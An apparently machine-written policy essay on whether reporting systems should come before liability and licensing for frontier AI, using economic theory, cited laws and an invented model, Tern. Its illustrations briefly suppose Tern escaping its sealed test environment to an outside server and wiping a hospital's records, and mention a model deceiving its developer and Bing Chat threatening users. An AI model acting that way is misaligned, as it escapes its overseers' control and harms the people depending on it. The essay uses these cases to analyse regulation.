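# Whether reporting systems should come before liability and licensing in frontier AI regulation

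## The reporting tools, the binding rules and the possible orders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them. Few companies can afford to train such models. Until recently, as Belfield noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), governments learned of a new model only when its developer announced it or chose to tell them beforehand. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws on these models, and members of the US Congress have introduced bills.

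The reporting systems in these laws and proposals include compute reporting, incident databases and model registries. They give authorities information without setting limits on what developers may do. Binding rules, mainly liability and licensing, set what developers may do or must pay for. The question is whether reporting systems must be working before binding rules begin, or whether governments should build both at once.

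Either order can go wrong. A premature rule takes effect before the information, standards or staff it needs exist, and may not achieve its purpose. A delayed rule arrives after avoidable harm has occurred, or after change has become much harder. Regulators of a fast-moving technology must risk one or the other, which is known as the evidence dilemma.

### Five tools and one developer

An invented example shows how the tools differ. A company named Northmoor plans to train a model, Tern, using 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and laws define which models they cover by the total used in training.

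Compute reporting is a duty to tell an authority about large training runs or large holdings of AI chips. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a detailed proposal from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, never took effect. According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, developers and hardware providers would have filed a notice every quarter about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any cluster of chips capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would need about five weeks to train Tern. Because each notice covered plans for the next six months, the bureau would have learned of Tern before training began and could have sent Northmoor questions.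 In Europe, *Article 52* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires Northmoor to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing a compute threshold or learning that it will. The company may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody reported, and it publishes a list of models with systemic risk. Neither notice by itself gives the authority power to stop the run.

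An incident database is a structured record of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Suppose that Tern escapes its sealed test environment and reaches an outside server, but nobody is hurt. This near miss fits the definition in Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which covers events that "did or could have caused harm". From January 2027, New York will require a report within 72 hours of a "critical safety incident", and a warning to police or another safety agency within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's statute, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, allows 15 days for a report. Statutory definitions can be narrower than Wei and Heim's. In New York, loss of control counts only if it causes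 death or bodily injury, so Northmoor probably would not have to report Tern's escape unless Tern had also deceived its developer. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would count loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

A New York incident report is short. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, it gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether internal use of the model was involved. Members of the public can also file reports. The state office that receives them will summarise the incidents for the governor and legislature in anonymised, aggregated form, and may recommend changes to the law. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes wider sharing. Developers would report harms and near misses to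 government, independent experts and one another, but only developers that contribute reports would receive those of other developers. Details of training runs would go only to government.

A model registry is an official list of models and their developers, with basic facts about each. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes one in which Northmoor would file an entry before releasing Tern to the public. The entry would give the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, a high-level description of its architecture, the results of any safety tests and the methods for monitoring it after release. Northmoor would confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The government would then know which models exist and whom to hold responsible. McKernon and colleagues compare this with the registration of ordinary companies, which must name an agent who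 can accept legal papers. In many industries, registration is the first step towards making lawsuits possible.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate those harmed, which courts enforce after the harm has happened. Suppose a hospital lets Tern manage its servers, Tern wipes the appointment system, and patients miss treatment. If the hospital sues Northmoor, it must show that Tern caused the loss and, under the usual rule of negligence, that Northmoor failed to take reasonable care. The court can then order Northmoor to pay. In early 2024, the policy analyst Dean Ball used cars to explain why this is difficult in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. If a driver maintains the brakes and they fail anyway, the manufacturer is probably responsible. Courts can reach that result because federal standards specify what a brake must do, down to five successive test stops from 60 miles an hour. Ball argued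 that nobody could yet write such a standard for a model like Tern.

Licensing requires official permission before a company trains or releases a model. Northmoor would submit its evidence to an authority and could not release Tern outside the company until the authority approved. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes licensing at release, where models reach the public only when the government can assure people that they are safe. Belfield considers requiring permission earlier, before a large training run, as regulators already do for rocket launches. The developer would first submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear plants prepare similar cases. In the United States, pre-release testing by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was still voluntary in August 2026.

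### Where the groups overlap

The five definitions look cleaner than the laws. Much depends on what happens to Northmoor if it files nothing, or files badly.

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) presents its registry as lighter than a licence. Developers would confidentially disclose the size, training methods, data and known capabilities of their models, and registration would not necessarily impose any other substantive duty. But the proposal would also make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model, and would punish inadequate or deceptive disclosure with at least removal from the register. An official who found Northmoor's entry inadequate could therefore take Tern off the market. When release depends on an accepted entry, a registry is effectively a licence if the registrar may judge the entry's contents, but remains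 a list if the registrar must accept every complete form.

New York has legislated something between reporting and licensing. Under *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state from 1 January 2027 without a current disclosure statement on file. This works like a licence requirement, but the section contains no safety test that a filing could fail. The developer has to disclose names, addresses, major owners and contact points, plus whatever else the office asks for. The specific penalty for not filing is also small, at $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 over a year, or about 0.07% of the $500 million in annual revenue above which a developer counts as large.

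New York's attorney general can seek heavier penalties, up to $1 million for a first failure to report an incident and up to $3 million for later ones. A reporting duty backed by fines is itself a binding rule. Some of these duties also go beyond reporting. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for departing from its own published safety framework, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, so the state can enforce commitments that Northmoor wrote to inform the public. New York does the same. Neither penalty is liability in the sense above, because the money goes to the state, and the New York act expressly creates no right for injured people to sue.

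The overlap can also grow with time. Belfield describes how each American reporting duty of 2024 could become stricter in stages. Advance notice of a training run would become a required risk assessment and then pre-approval. Reports on data centres would become usage records and inspections. Companies that once shared test results would need a regulator's permission to release their models. No single step would clearly mark a government's switch from collecting information to controlling conduct.

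A government can therefore put reporting ahead of every binding rule only if reporting is voluntary. Even if reporting is mandatory, the government can gather information for a while before it starts judging models or making developers pay for harm, and the dispute over order is about whether it should.

### Four positions on the order

Hadfield and colleagues argue that reporting should come first because governments cannot aim rules well at a technology whose scale, training and capabilities only its builders can see. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, also puts reporting requirements and whistleblower protections first, because they improve security without significantly hindering innovation. The institute's essay *Radical Optionality* adds that governments need years to build the capacity to oversee such systems, so they must start before the systems arrive. Rosenbacke,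 Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a version that begins without legislation. They ask laboratories to first publish who inside them can stop a release. Contracts would then give outsiders the power to stop one, and law would come last.

Others would build the reporting tools and the binding rules together. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues list safety standards, enforcement by a supervisory authority and licensing as things governments will probably need to consider, and argue that uncertainty about the best approach "should not impede immediate action". The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach. The bill combines incident reporting with risk-management frameworks and independent audits, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of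 Advanced AI* (2026). It has no general licence for models, though it would license some of the auditors.

*Check Before Launch*, Sexton's (2026) memo for the think tank Third Way, argues for binding rules first. Sexton wants mandatory vetting before release, and would block the release of any model that fails, because a developer can leave a voluntary arrangement at any time. The memo also calls for raising CAISI's budget from $15 million a year to at least $100 million and treats that money as a condition of credible vetting, so Sexton is closer to building both than the label "binding rules first" suggests. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, is firmer about who must hold power. It would let private assessors take over some of the work in time, but only if the government always keeps the authority to act when they fail.

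Ball's 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional makes the case for waiting most plainly. It argues that scientific research should come first, then technical standards, then laws, because a law that punishes bad outcomes before anyone can define a properly functioning model will blame developers for misuse that was not their fault. Waiting in this sense includes public money for research and work by the federal standards agency, but not a reporting mandate as the necessary first step. Ball's views have since moved. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers as such, whatever the model or its use. The 2024 essay is therefore cited here for an argument that others may hold, not as Ball's present opinion. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a more recent sceptic, considers rules for the uses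 of AI broadly feasible but sees structural limits on regulating development at the global frontier.

### Three senses of "before"

People who seem to disagree about the order may only mean different things by "before". A tool is enacted before another if the legislature passes it earlier, and in force before another if its duties start earlier. It is working before another if usable information already reaches an office whose staff can act on it.

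New York's RAISE Act shows how far apart these dates can be. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027, but the new office doesn't have to send the governor and legislature its reports on incidents until January 2028, about two years after the first signature. If the state passed a licensing law in mid-2027, the reporting law would already be enacted and in force, but the licensing authority might still have very little reported information to use.

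The gap can be longer. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology notes that the federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 still lacked a settled definition of the incidents companies must report four years after it passed. The Institute finds the same weakness in a binding framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release one if the evaluation overran a deadline, so the requirement would bind only as far as the agency had the staff and equipment to keep up.

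These distinctions change what each of the four positions would require. The FRONTIER Act would enact all its parts on one day but bring them into force in steps. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks and on the licensing of auditors, while large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and commission a first audit. Someone who favours building both together can easily accept that interval. Requiring only that reporting be enacted first is a modest demand, since a legislature could hold both votes in one week, but requiring a working reporting system first might postpone licensing for years.

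Most of the evidence concerns the third sense. A regulator learns nothing from a database that has been required by law but not built, no matter how early the law was passed.

### The kinds of evidence

No government has tried the same AI rules in different orders and compared the results, so the evidence has to come from several kinds of analysis. Economic theory can help determine when it is worth gathering information before acting, but the answer depends on how fast harm grows and how hard mistakes are to reverse, which theory can't establish for frontier AI. Legal analysis can identify what a licence or a lawsuit needs to function, such as a definition or a means of proof, but an agency may have every legal power it needs and still perform badly.

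Other sectors provide evidence about outcomes. Statistical studies of telecoms, electricity and climate policy compare countries that introduced reforms in different orders. But countries do not choose the order at random, and a capable state may both start with a regulator and do well for other reasons. Case histories show more about how the order affects results, but they are prone to selection bias. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older control mechanisms, from the football referee to the trading halt on stock exchanges, and found that almost every one began as a single rule at a single point. This gives some support for starting small, but a list of mechanisms that people still remember leaves out the small starts that failed, and it cannot show whether a stricter start would have prevented more harm. Wei and Heim draw on nine industries for a narrower purpose, the design of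 incident reporting. Borrowing from other sectors is safer there because the question is how to build a reporting system, not when to introduce it.

The record of AI laws is the only direct evidence on which order works best, and much of it does not exist yet. New York's incident reporting duty, for example, starts only in January 2027. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce facts for later decisions. This is sensible, but it makes the evidence depend partly on the order already chosen. A state without mandatory reports will have fewer incidents on file, which may look like a reason to wait.

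## Economic theory on acting early, waiting and paying for information

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic problem in 1980. While a technology is young, a government can change it cheaply but can't foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, firms and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's dilemma assumes that people learn about harm mainly by using a technology, and that control gets harder as use spreads. He advised governments to favour decisions they could correct later, because he doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem.

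The evidence dilemma is a recent version of the same problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* takes the term from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review by 96 experts. They warned that waiting could make mitigation impossible. Waiting therefore looks like a worse mistake than acting too early, because a government can drop an unnecessary rule.

It is less certain that governments actually drop unnecessary rules. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that bad rules and inaction are not the only choices, since people can change regulations as they learn. But they concede that lawmakers struggle to agree and that rules tend to persist even when new evidence counts against them. Early rules can also target the wrong harm. They recall that railway authorities worried that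 passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the danger of exploding boilers.

### Two kinds of irreversible mistake

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, formalized part of this problem. Suppose a government can build on wild land now or later, but can never restore the land afterwards. If it expects to learn more about what the land is worth, building today gives up the chance to use that knowledge. The expected benefits of building today must therefore exceed its ordinary costs by enough to make up for that loss, even if the government is indifferent to risk. Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by waiting. According to the OECD, the argument requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Arrow and Fisher's version also requires what Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option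 Value*, called independent learning, in which information arrives with time whether or not anyone builds.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book applied similar reasoning to business. A firm that can postpone an irreversible investment holds something like a financial option, which it gives up by investing. This assumes that the opportunity will still exist next year and that the firm can observe the market without investing. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how this option value relates to quasi-option value. Quasi-option value is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net gain from waiting.

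For AI, the theory's advice depends on which act is irreversible, as building on the land is. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies. If such a release can do lasting harm, the release is the irreversible step, and the theory favours restricting it early. But a rule can do lasting harm too. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. Repealing a rule doesn't bring back research that nobody did, so losses of this kind favour waiting. Anyone who argues from option value therefore has to show whether a harmful release or a mistaken rule is harder to undo.

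A reform can itself be an uncertain investment. In *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, Dewatripont and Roland (1995) modelled governments in post-communist Eastern Europe choosing the speed and order of large reforms when nobody knows how the reforms will turn out, either for the country or for particular people. They found that a gradual package may be easier to start than a "big bang", and that the best order creates constituencies for later reforms. On this view, reporting would go first partly because it creates people with a stake in the next step, such as auditors and officials who read the filings. But reporting might also satisfy the public demand for action and leave nobody pressing for licensing, and the model doesn't show which would happen with AI.

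Gradual reform also leaves less to undo. Merlevede and Schoors (2005), in *On the speed of economic reform*, estimated how reform, growth and foreign investment affected one another in 25 transition countries, then simulated fast and slow reform. Even a fairly small chance of reversal made the slow path better. They estimated that a reversal did more damage the more a country had already reformed. Reversing AI rules could easily do more damage in the same way once companies have built compliance departments around them. The advantage of the slow path carries over less well to AI, because delay in those countries mostly meant forgone growth, while delay in regulating AI could mean irreparable harm.

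### A two-period example

A small example can show how these forces trade off. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for frontier AI.

In a hypothetical case, a new class of models has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and unregulated, it causes harm of 100 in each of two periods. A binding rule costs 15 per period and prevents 80% of the harm. A reporting system costs 2 in total and reveals after the first period whether the class is dangerous. Without reports, the government can't trace any harm to the models, so it doesn't learn whether they are dangerous.

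Never acting leads to expected harm of 20 per period, or 40 in total. Keeping the rule for both periods costs 30 and leaves expected harm of 4 per period, for a total of 38.

If the government starts with reporting alone, the reports cost 2 and the expected harm in the first period is 20. The government then adopts the rule only if the class proves dangerous, which has a 20% chance. In that case the rule would cost 15 and the remaining harm would be 20. This adds 7 (20% of 35), for a total expected cost of 29.

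If the government starts with both reporting and the rule, the first period costs 21: 2 for the reports, 15 for the rule and 4 in remaining harm. The second period again adds 7. There is an 80% chance that the class proves safe and the government repeals the rule, at a cost of R. This includes political effort, compliance systems that companies write off and business that never returns. The expected total is 28 + 0.8R, which is below 29 only if R is below 1.25.

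| Plan | 20% chance of danger | 25% chance of danger | 20% chance, reports work half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Rule in both periods, no reporting | 38 | 40 | 38 |
| Reporting first, then decide | 29 | 35.75 | 35 |
| Reporting and rule together, repeal if safe | 28 + 0.8R | 30.75 + 0.75R | 34 + 0.4R |
| Repeal cost at which the last two plans tie | 1.25 | about 6.7 | 2.5 |

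In the first column, buying information matters more than the order. The best plan without reports costs 38, while both plans with reports cost under 30 if repeal is cheap. The two kinds of option value also differ here. Learning the truth in the second period is worth 12 to a government that has held back the rule. Holding back cost it 1 in the first period, so the net gain from waiting is 11, before subtracting the 2 it pays for the reports.

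The two orders differ only in what happens during the first period and in the risk of repeal. Write *p* for the chance of danger, *H* for the harm per period, *e* for the share of harm the rule prevents and *c* for the rule's cost per period. Building both together wins when

*peH* − *c* > (1 − *p*)*R*

The left side is the rule's net saving before the government knows whether there is danger. In the first column, it is only 16 − 15 = 1. At a 25% chance of danger it is 5, and the government can accept a repeal cost of about 6.7, almost half of what the rule costs for a whole period. Below 18.75% the left side is negative, and reporting first is better even if repeal is free. Experts disagree about the risks of AI by far more than the gap between 18.75% and 25%, so anyone who claims that the theory supports one order is probably relying on an unstated estimate of the danger.

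Suppose instead that reporting is unreliable, so that reports reveal the truth half the time and otherwise reveal nothing. A government that learns nothing still sees a 20% chance of danger, which is just high enough to justify the rule, so it adopts the rule or keeps it. Because it repeals the rule less often, the acceptable repeal cost doubles to 2.5. Unreliable reporting therefore makes building both together more attractive relative to reporting first. It also makes reporting less valuable in any order. Starting with reports now saves 3 over the best plan without them, down from 9. If the chance of danger is 25% and the reports still work only half the time, reporting first costs about 41.4, while imposing the rule and never collecting a report costs 40.

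Irreversible harm is an even stronger reason to begin with the rule. Suppose that a dangerous class released without a rule goes on causing harm of 100 in the second period, whatever the government then does. Reporting first now costs 42, which is worse than never acting, because the government cannot use the reports to prevent that harm. The best plan therefore begins with the rule. The government should add reporting if repeal costs less than 12.5, and otherwise keep the rule without it.

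### The option to wait

*The Value of Waiting*, an essay by Rinehart (2025) for the American Enterprise Institute, uses ideas from finance to argue for delay. A regulator can act now or hold its authority in reserve. Passing a new rule gives up flexibility, so the rule has to do more than produce a net benefit today. Rinehart worries most about state legislatures that rush to give companies certainty and get the rules wrong.

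The example supports part of this. If repeal costs 5, building both together costs 32, against 29 for reporting first. But flexibility is valuable only if the government learns something. If it waits one period, collects no information, and then decides on the same 20% estimate, it will adopt the rule one period late at a total cost of 39, which is worse than adopting it at once. Rinehart expects regulators to understand later what needs regulating, but doesn't explain how they will gain that understanding. Rinehart does remark that detection matters more than prevention if the worry is existential risk, which is a reason to build reporting systems now.

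Rinehart's other argument seems to me stronger than the financial one. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, in addition to consumer protection law, product recalls and court cases. Harm that these already prevent can't be counted as a benefit of a new rule. In the example, the first-period rule would no longer be worth its cost if existing law prevented just over 6% of the harm. But a count of documents doesn't show that existing law prevents even that much of the harm from frontier AI, since a rule on algorithmic discrimination may do nothing about a model that breaks out of its test environment.

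### Who produces the evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds to the demand that evidence come before regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom made that demand in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. In an essay the same year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors asked that highly committal policies address only risks that meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues object that a government that waits for evidence will get a skewed sample of it, because some harms are hard to measure, a system can run well for years before its first disaster, and companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the fault but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

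Some evidence may never be created. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down the dangers of their products, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A developer that fears lawsuits and has no duty to keep records has a reason to keep few.

Their answer depends on the distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. Poor understanding of the risks can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, since those rules exist to improve understanding and the worst likely outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. In the example, this distinction corresponds to the difference between spending 2 and spending 15.

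Casper and colleagues list fifteen objectives of this kind. One is a government institute to study AI risks. Nine would have developers document their work:

- registration of each frontier model
- its specification and basic facts
- internal risk assessments
- assessments by independent third parties
- plans to reduce risks to society
- monitoring after release
- security measures
- computing resources
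- shutdown procedures

One more would open the documents to authorities and, in redacted form, to the public, and another would let courts compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors. The rest cover labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. By their count, the United States had fully achieved only the institute as of February 2025, and none of the seven jurisdictions they examined had adopted the court comparison.

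The measures on the list do more than gather information, despite the word "process". A requirement to hire an outside assessor, for example, governs a developer's conduct. Once courts compare safety records, those of the more careful companies can become a standard that others must meet or risk liability. Casper and colleagues expect this and welcome it as a race to the top. To the objection that this is a slippery slope, they reply that stricter rules would follow only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from its own access to information. I find that convincing as a defence of reporting, but it leaves open whether a binding rule should start at the same time.

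The two camps have also moved closer together, and both now want governments to generate evidence. Casper and colleagues criticized the 2024 essay by Bommasani and co-authors for setting milestones too vague to act on, such as a taxonomy of risks. Bommasani then became a lead writer of the California Report, which recommends transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and adverse event reporting.

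The California Report adds that policy should draw on modelling, simulation and historical comparison as well as observed harm. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. A government that accepts such evidence may have grounds for a binding rule before an incident database contains any entries.

One of the report's historical cases, computer security, comes close to Collingridge's pattern. Researchers were writing about poor computer security by 1976. In 1988 a graduate student's program, meant only to count the machines on the internet, compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Policymakers dealt with incidents one at a time, and by the early 2000s the flaws had become part of a commercial network. It is harder to say what rule a government should have passed in 1976.

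### What tobacco and fossil fuels can prove

Both Casper and colleagues and the California Report cite two industries that knew more than they admitted. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first American regulation, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each packet. Litigation eventually forced the companies to disclose their evidence, and they settled with state attorneys general in 1998. In the oil industry, a 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. Researchers at ExxonMobil later projected warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

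Casper and colleagues note that a doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and that members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 used similar language in 2024.

The tobacco and oil cases are good evidence that companies may hide what they know, which makes voluntary disclosure a weak basis for regulation. They are weaker evidence about when to act, because both dangers turned out to be real. A fair test would also include false alarms, where the people asking for more research were right. The California Report does not claim that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies.

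The tobacco case also supports "reporting first" less strongly than those who cite it suggest. Independent studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and the Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964. The government had usable information for years and did little with it. Disclosure of the companies' files might have shortened the delay, but the main failure was in turning evidence into binding rules, which a reporting system doesn't do by itself.

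### Learning from tests and learning from use

Economists have also studied the related question of how fast society should adopt AI, and their models make different assumptions about where knowledge comes from. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology. The technology grows faster than the old one but may cause a disaster, and a sector that has switched may be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so it is best to let the technology spread slowly at first and faster later. Their illustration assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average of 20 years before it would arrive, and that half the sectors could not switch back. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years.

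Their most surprising result is that faster growth can call for slower adoption. If the new technology makes output grow by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. This is because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, while a short delay only slightly reduces its large future benefits. The result holds only if the damage would exceed what the technology produces. If the damage would be smaller, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

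Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector would fix that, but the government would need detailed information to set it. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that a cruder policy, temporarily keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors, can always improve on no regulation. So a government with only rough knowledge of the damage can still do some good with a binding rule. Whether it should use a rule or liability is a separate question, and in Steven Shavell's classic comparison the answer depends partly on who knows more about the risk.

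Acemoglu and Lensman assume, as Arrow and Fisher did, that information arrives with time however few people use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and shows how much depends on this assumption. In his model, people discover harm only by using AI, and wider adoption makes discovery more likely. Suppose AI yields a benefit of 1 per period, and causes damage of 4 per period if it is harmful. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If people can abandon AI once they have seen harm, a first period of full adoption also reveals whether it is harmful. Over two periods, ignoring discounting, adoption is then worthwhile up to a 40% chance of harm. At 40%, society expects to lose 0.6 in the first period and gain 0.6 in the second.

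When adoption is irreversible, Gans's results depend on the planner's initial beliefs. An optimistic planner slows adoption, while a pessimistic one may allow a little in order to learn from it.

In AI law, tests before release are lab learning, while an incident database relies mostly on learning from use. A licence that keeps models off the market therefore also keeps incidents out of the database. This can reverse the result of the two-period example. Suppose reports always reveal the truth when there is no rule, but only half the time under one. With a 20% chance of danger, building both together then costs at least 34, even if repeal is free, while reporting first still costs 29.

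However, licensing might produce as much knowledge as it suppresses, because applicants would have to submit test results, which an incident database doesn't collect. Gans thinks lab tests work worst where harm depends on how people respond to a system, as with social media algorithms or AI in schools. But tests are the only sensible way to learn whether a model can help someone make a weapon, because finding out through public use would be dangerous.

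### When information goes out of date

All these arguments are harder to apply when capabilities grow fast. The California Report, published in June 2025, noted that the evidence on weapons risks and loss of control had grown since its March draft. It also said that most experts thought AI models could not complete multi-day programming projects on their own. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

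Regulators learn very little on that timescale if they only wait to see whether a disaster happens. With Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, a year without disaster lowers the estimated chance of one from 20% to only about 19.2%. Several generations of models may come out in that year, and the older models' safety record may not apply to the newer ones. Rinehart's option has the same weakness, because options usually expire and a regulator can no longer prevent an irreversible release once it has happened.

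Casper and colleagues' proposals hold up better, because duties to register models and report incidents don't depend on which risk turns out to matter. The information in the filings still goes out of date, though. If a report on last year's models is informative about this year's only half the time, it corresponds to the half-working system in the table.

The longer reporting takes, the more is lost by going without a rule. In the example, each period spent waiting for usable reports costs 1 more without the rule than with it. If those reports take four model generations to arrive, the acceptable repeal cost rises from 1.25 to 5. A delay that long is plausible. Anthropic warned in late February 2025 that its next model might well need stricter safeguards against misuse for weapons, and by May it had applied them to Claude Opus 4. At that pace, New York's two-year wait for its first summary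 of incidents could span several generations.

But arguments for regulating early because AI is advancing fast tend to overlook that rules also go out of date. The first-period rule in the example is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 75% of the harm. A rule that covers models above a fixed amount of training compute could soon prevent less than that. The California Report observes that developers now need less compute to reach a given level of performance, and that they get part of their gains by using more compute when a model runs. Fast progress therefore weakens the case for any rule that can't change along with the models, as well as the case for waiting to learn.

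Legislatures can partly control how hard a rule is to repeal. A rule that lapses unless lawmakers renew it is easier to drop, though companies may put off complying if they expect it to lapse. Lawmakers can also pass a rule that takes effect only when a model reaches a specified result in testing. This avoids waiting for a new vote, but someone the government trusts still has to run the test and report the result.

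## What licensing and liability need from reporting, and how they change it

Licensing and liability both use information that reporting systems could supply. Some of this information is essential and some is only useful, but even the essential information isn't always needed before licensing or liability rules take effect. For example, a licensing office may need incident reports from the day it grants its first licence, but not from the years before.

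### One licence application

Suppose Congress requires a licence before release, and Northmoor, the invented developer, applies for one for its model Tern.

The office must first decide who has to apply. Compute reports seem well suited to this, since Tern's 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would put it above a threshold of 10²⁶. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, doubt that such a threshold tracks risk, because smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. Companies also design around thresholds, as Nvidia did when the United States restricted exports of powerful chips and it made a slower chip that fell just below the limit. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that many thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which got much of their ability from further training after the main run.

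An office that licenses training runs would need compute reports to find Northmoor, because a company can train a model and use it internally for months without telling anyone. If the office licensed releases instead, it could find Northmoor through the advertising Northmoor needs to sell Tern.

A registry would help the office keep track of applicants. American arms exporters, for example, must generally register with the State Department before they can get an export licence. But registration can be the first step of the licence application, so the arms example gives no reason to run a registry for years before issuing licences.

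Next, the office needs a standard, which is harder to supply. Guha and colleagues point out that tests before release work best when they imitate real use, as crash tests imitate common crashes. Nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when it is released, so no single test could show that Tern is safe for hospitals, banks and schools. This is a strong objection to a licence that certifies Tern as safe in general, but a weaker one to a licence that requires testing only whether Tern could help an amateur make a pathogen, because that test can be designed around a specific harm. Even a narrow test needs a baseline for what people can already find without the model. In 2023 a widely reported study found that chatbots could point students towards pandemic pathogens, but Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia.

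Incident reports can improve a standard for ordinary failures. If several hospitals reported that AI agents had wiped their records, the office would know to test how Tern behaves when it has access to a server. The office would have to rely on research and experiments for harms that have never happened.

Someone must then test Tern, and reporting systems do almost nothing to help with this. Guha and colleagues suggest third-party audits because the government lacks technical staff. In 2024 they judged the AI auditing industry to be at a very early stage, without agreed standards or a body of certified auditors independent of their clients. Testing also takes time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 2.8 years to review drug applications between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months, though researchers thought the agency might have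 saved time by relying on less evidence. Newer models could easily surpass Tern during a ten-month review.

*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on the same research, estimates that the agency, eligibility criteria and test standards for licensing would take "months, if not years to establish". That is a good reason to expect licensing to start later than reporting, but a weaker reason to postpone work on licensing until reporting has succeeded. A government that spent three years only collecting incident reports would still have to do most of the work of training examiners and writing tests.

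Suppose the testers find that Tern can break into hospital equipment, and the office refuses the licence. Northmoor can challenge the refusal in court, and American judges set aside agency decisions they find arbitrary. How much evidence the office needs depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the statute requires the office to show that Tern is dangerous, it will want incident data from similar models as well as test results. If Northmoor has to show that Tern is acceptably safe, the office can refuse because Northmoor's evidence is insufficient.

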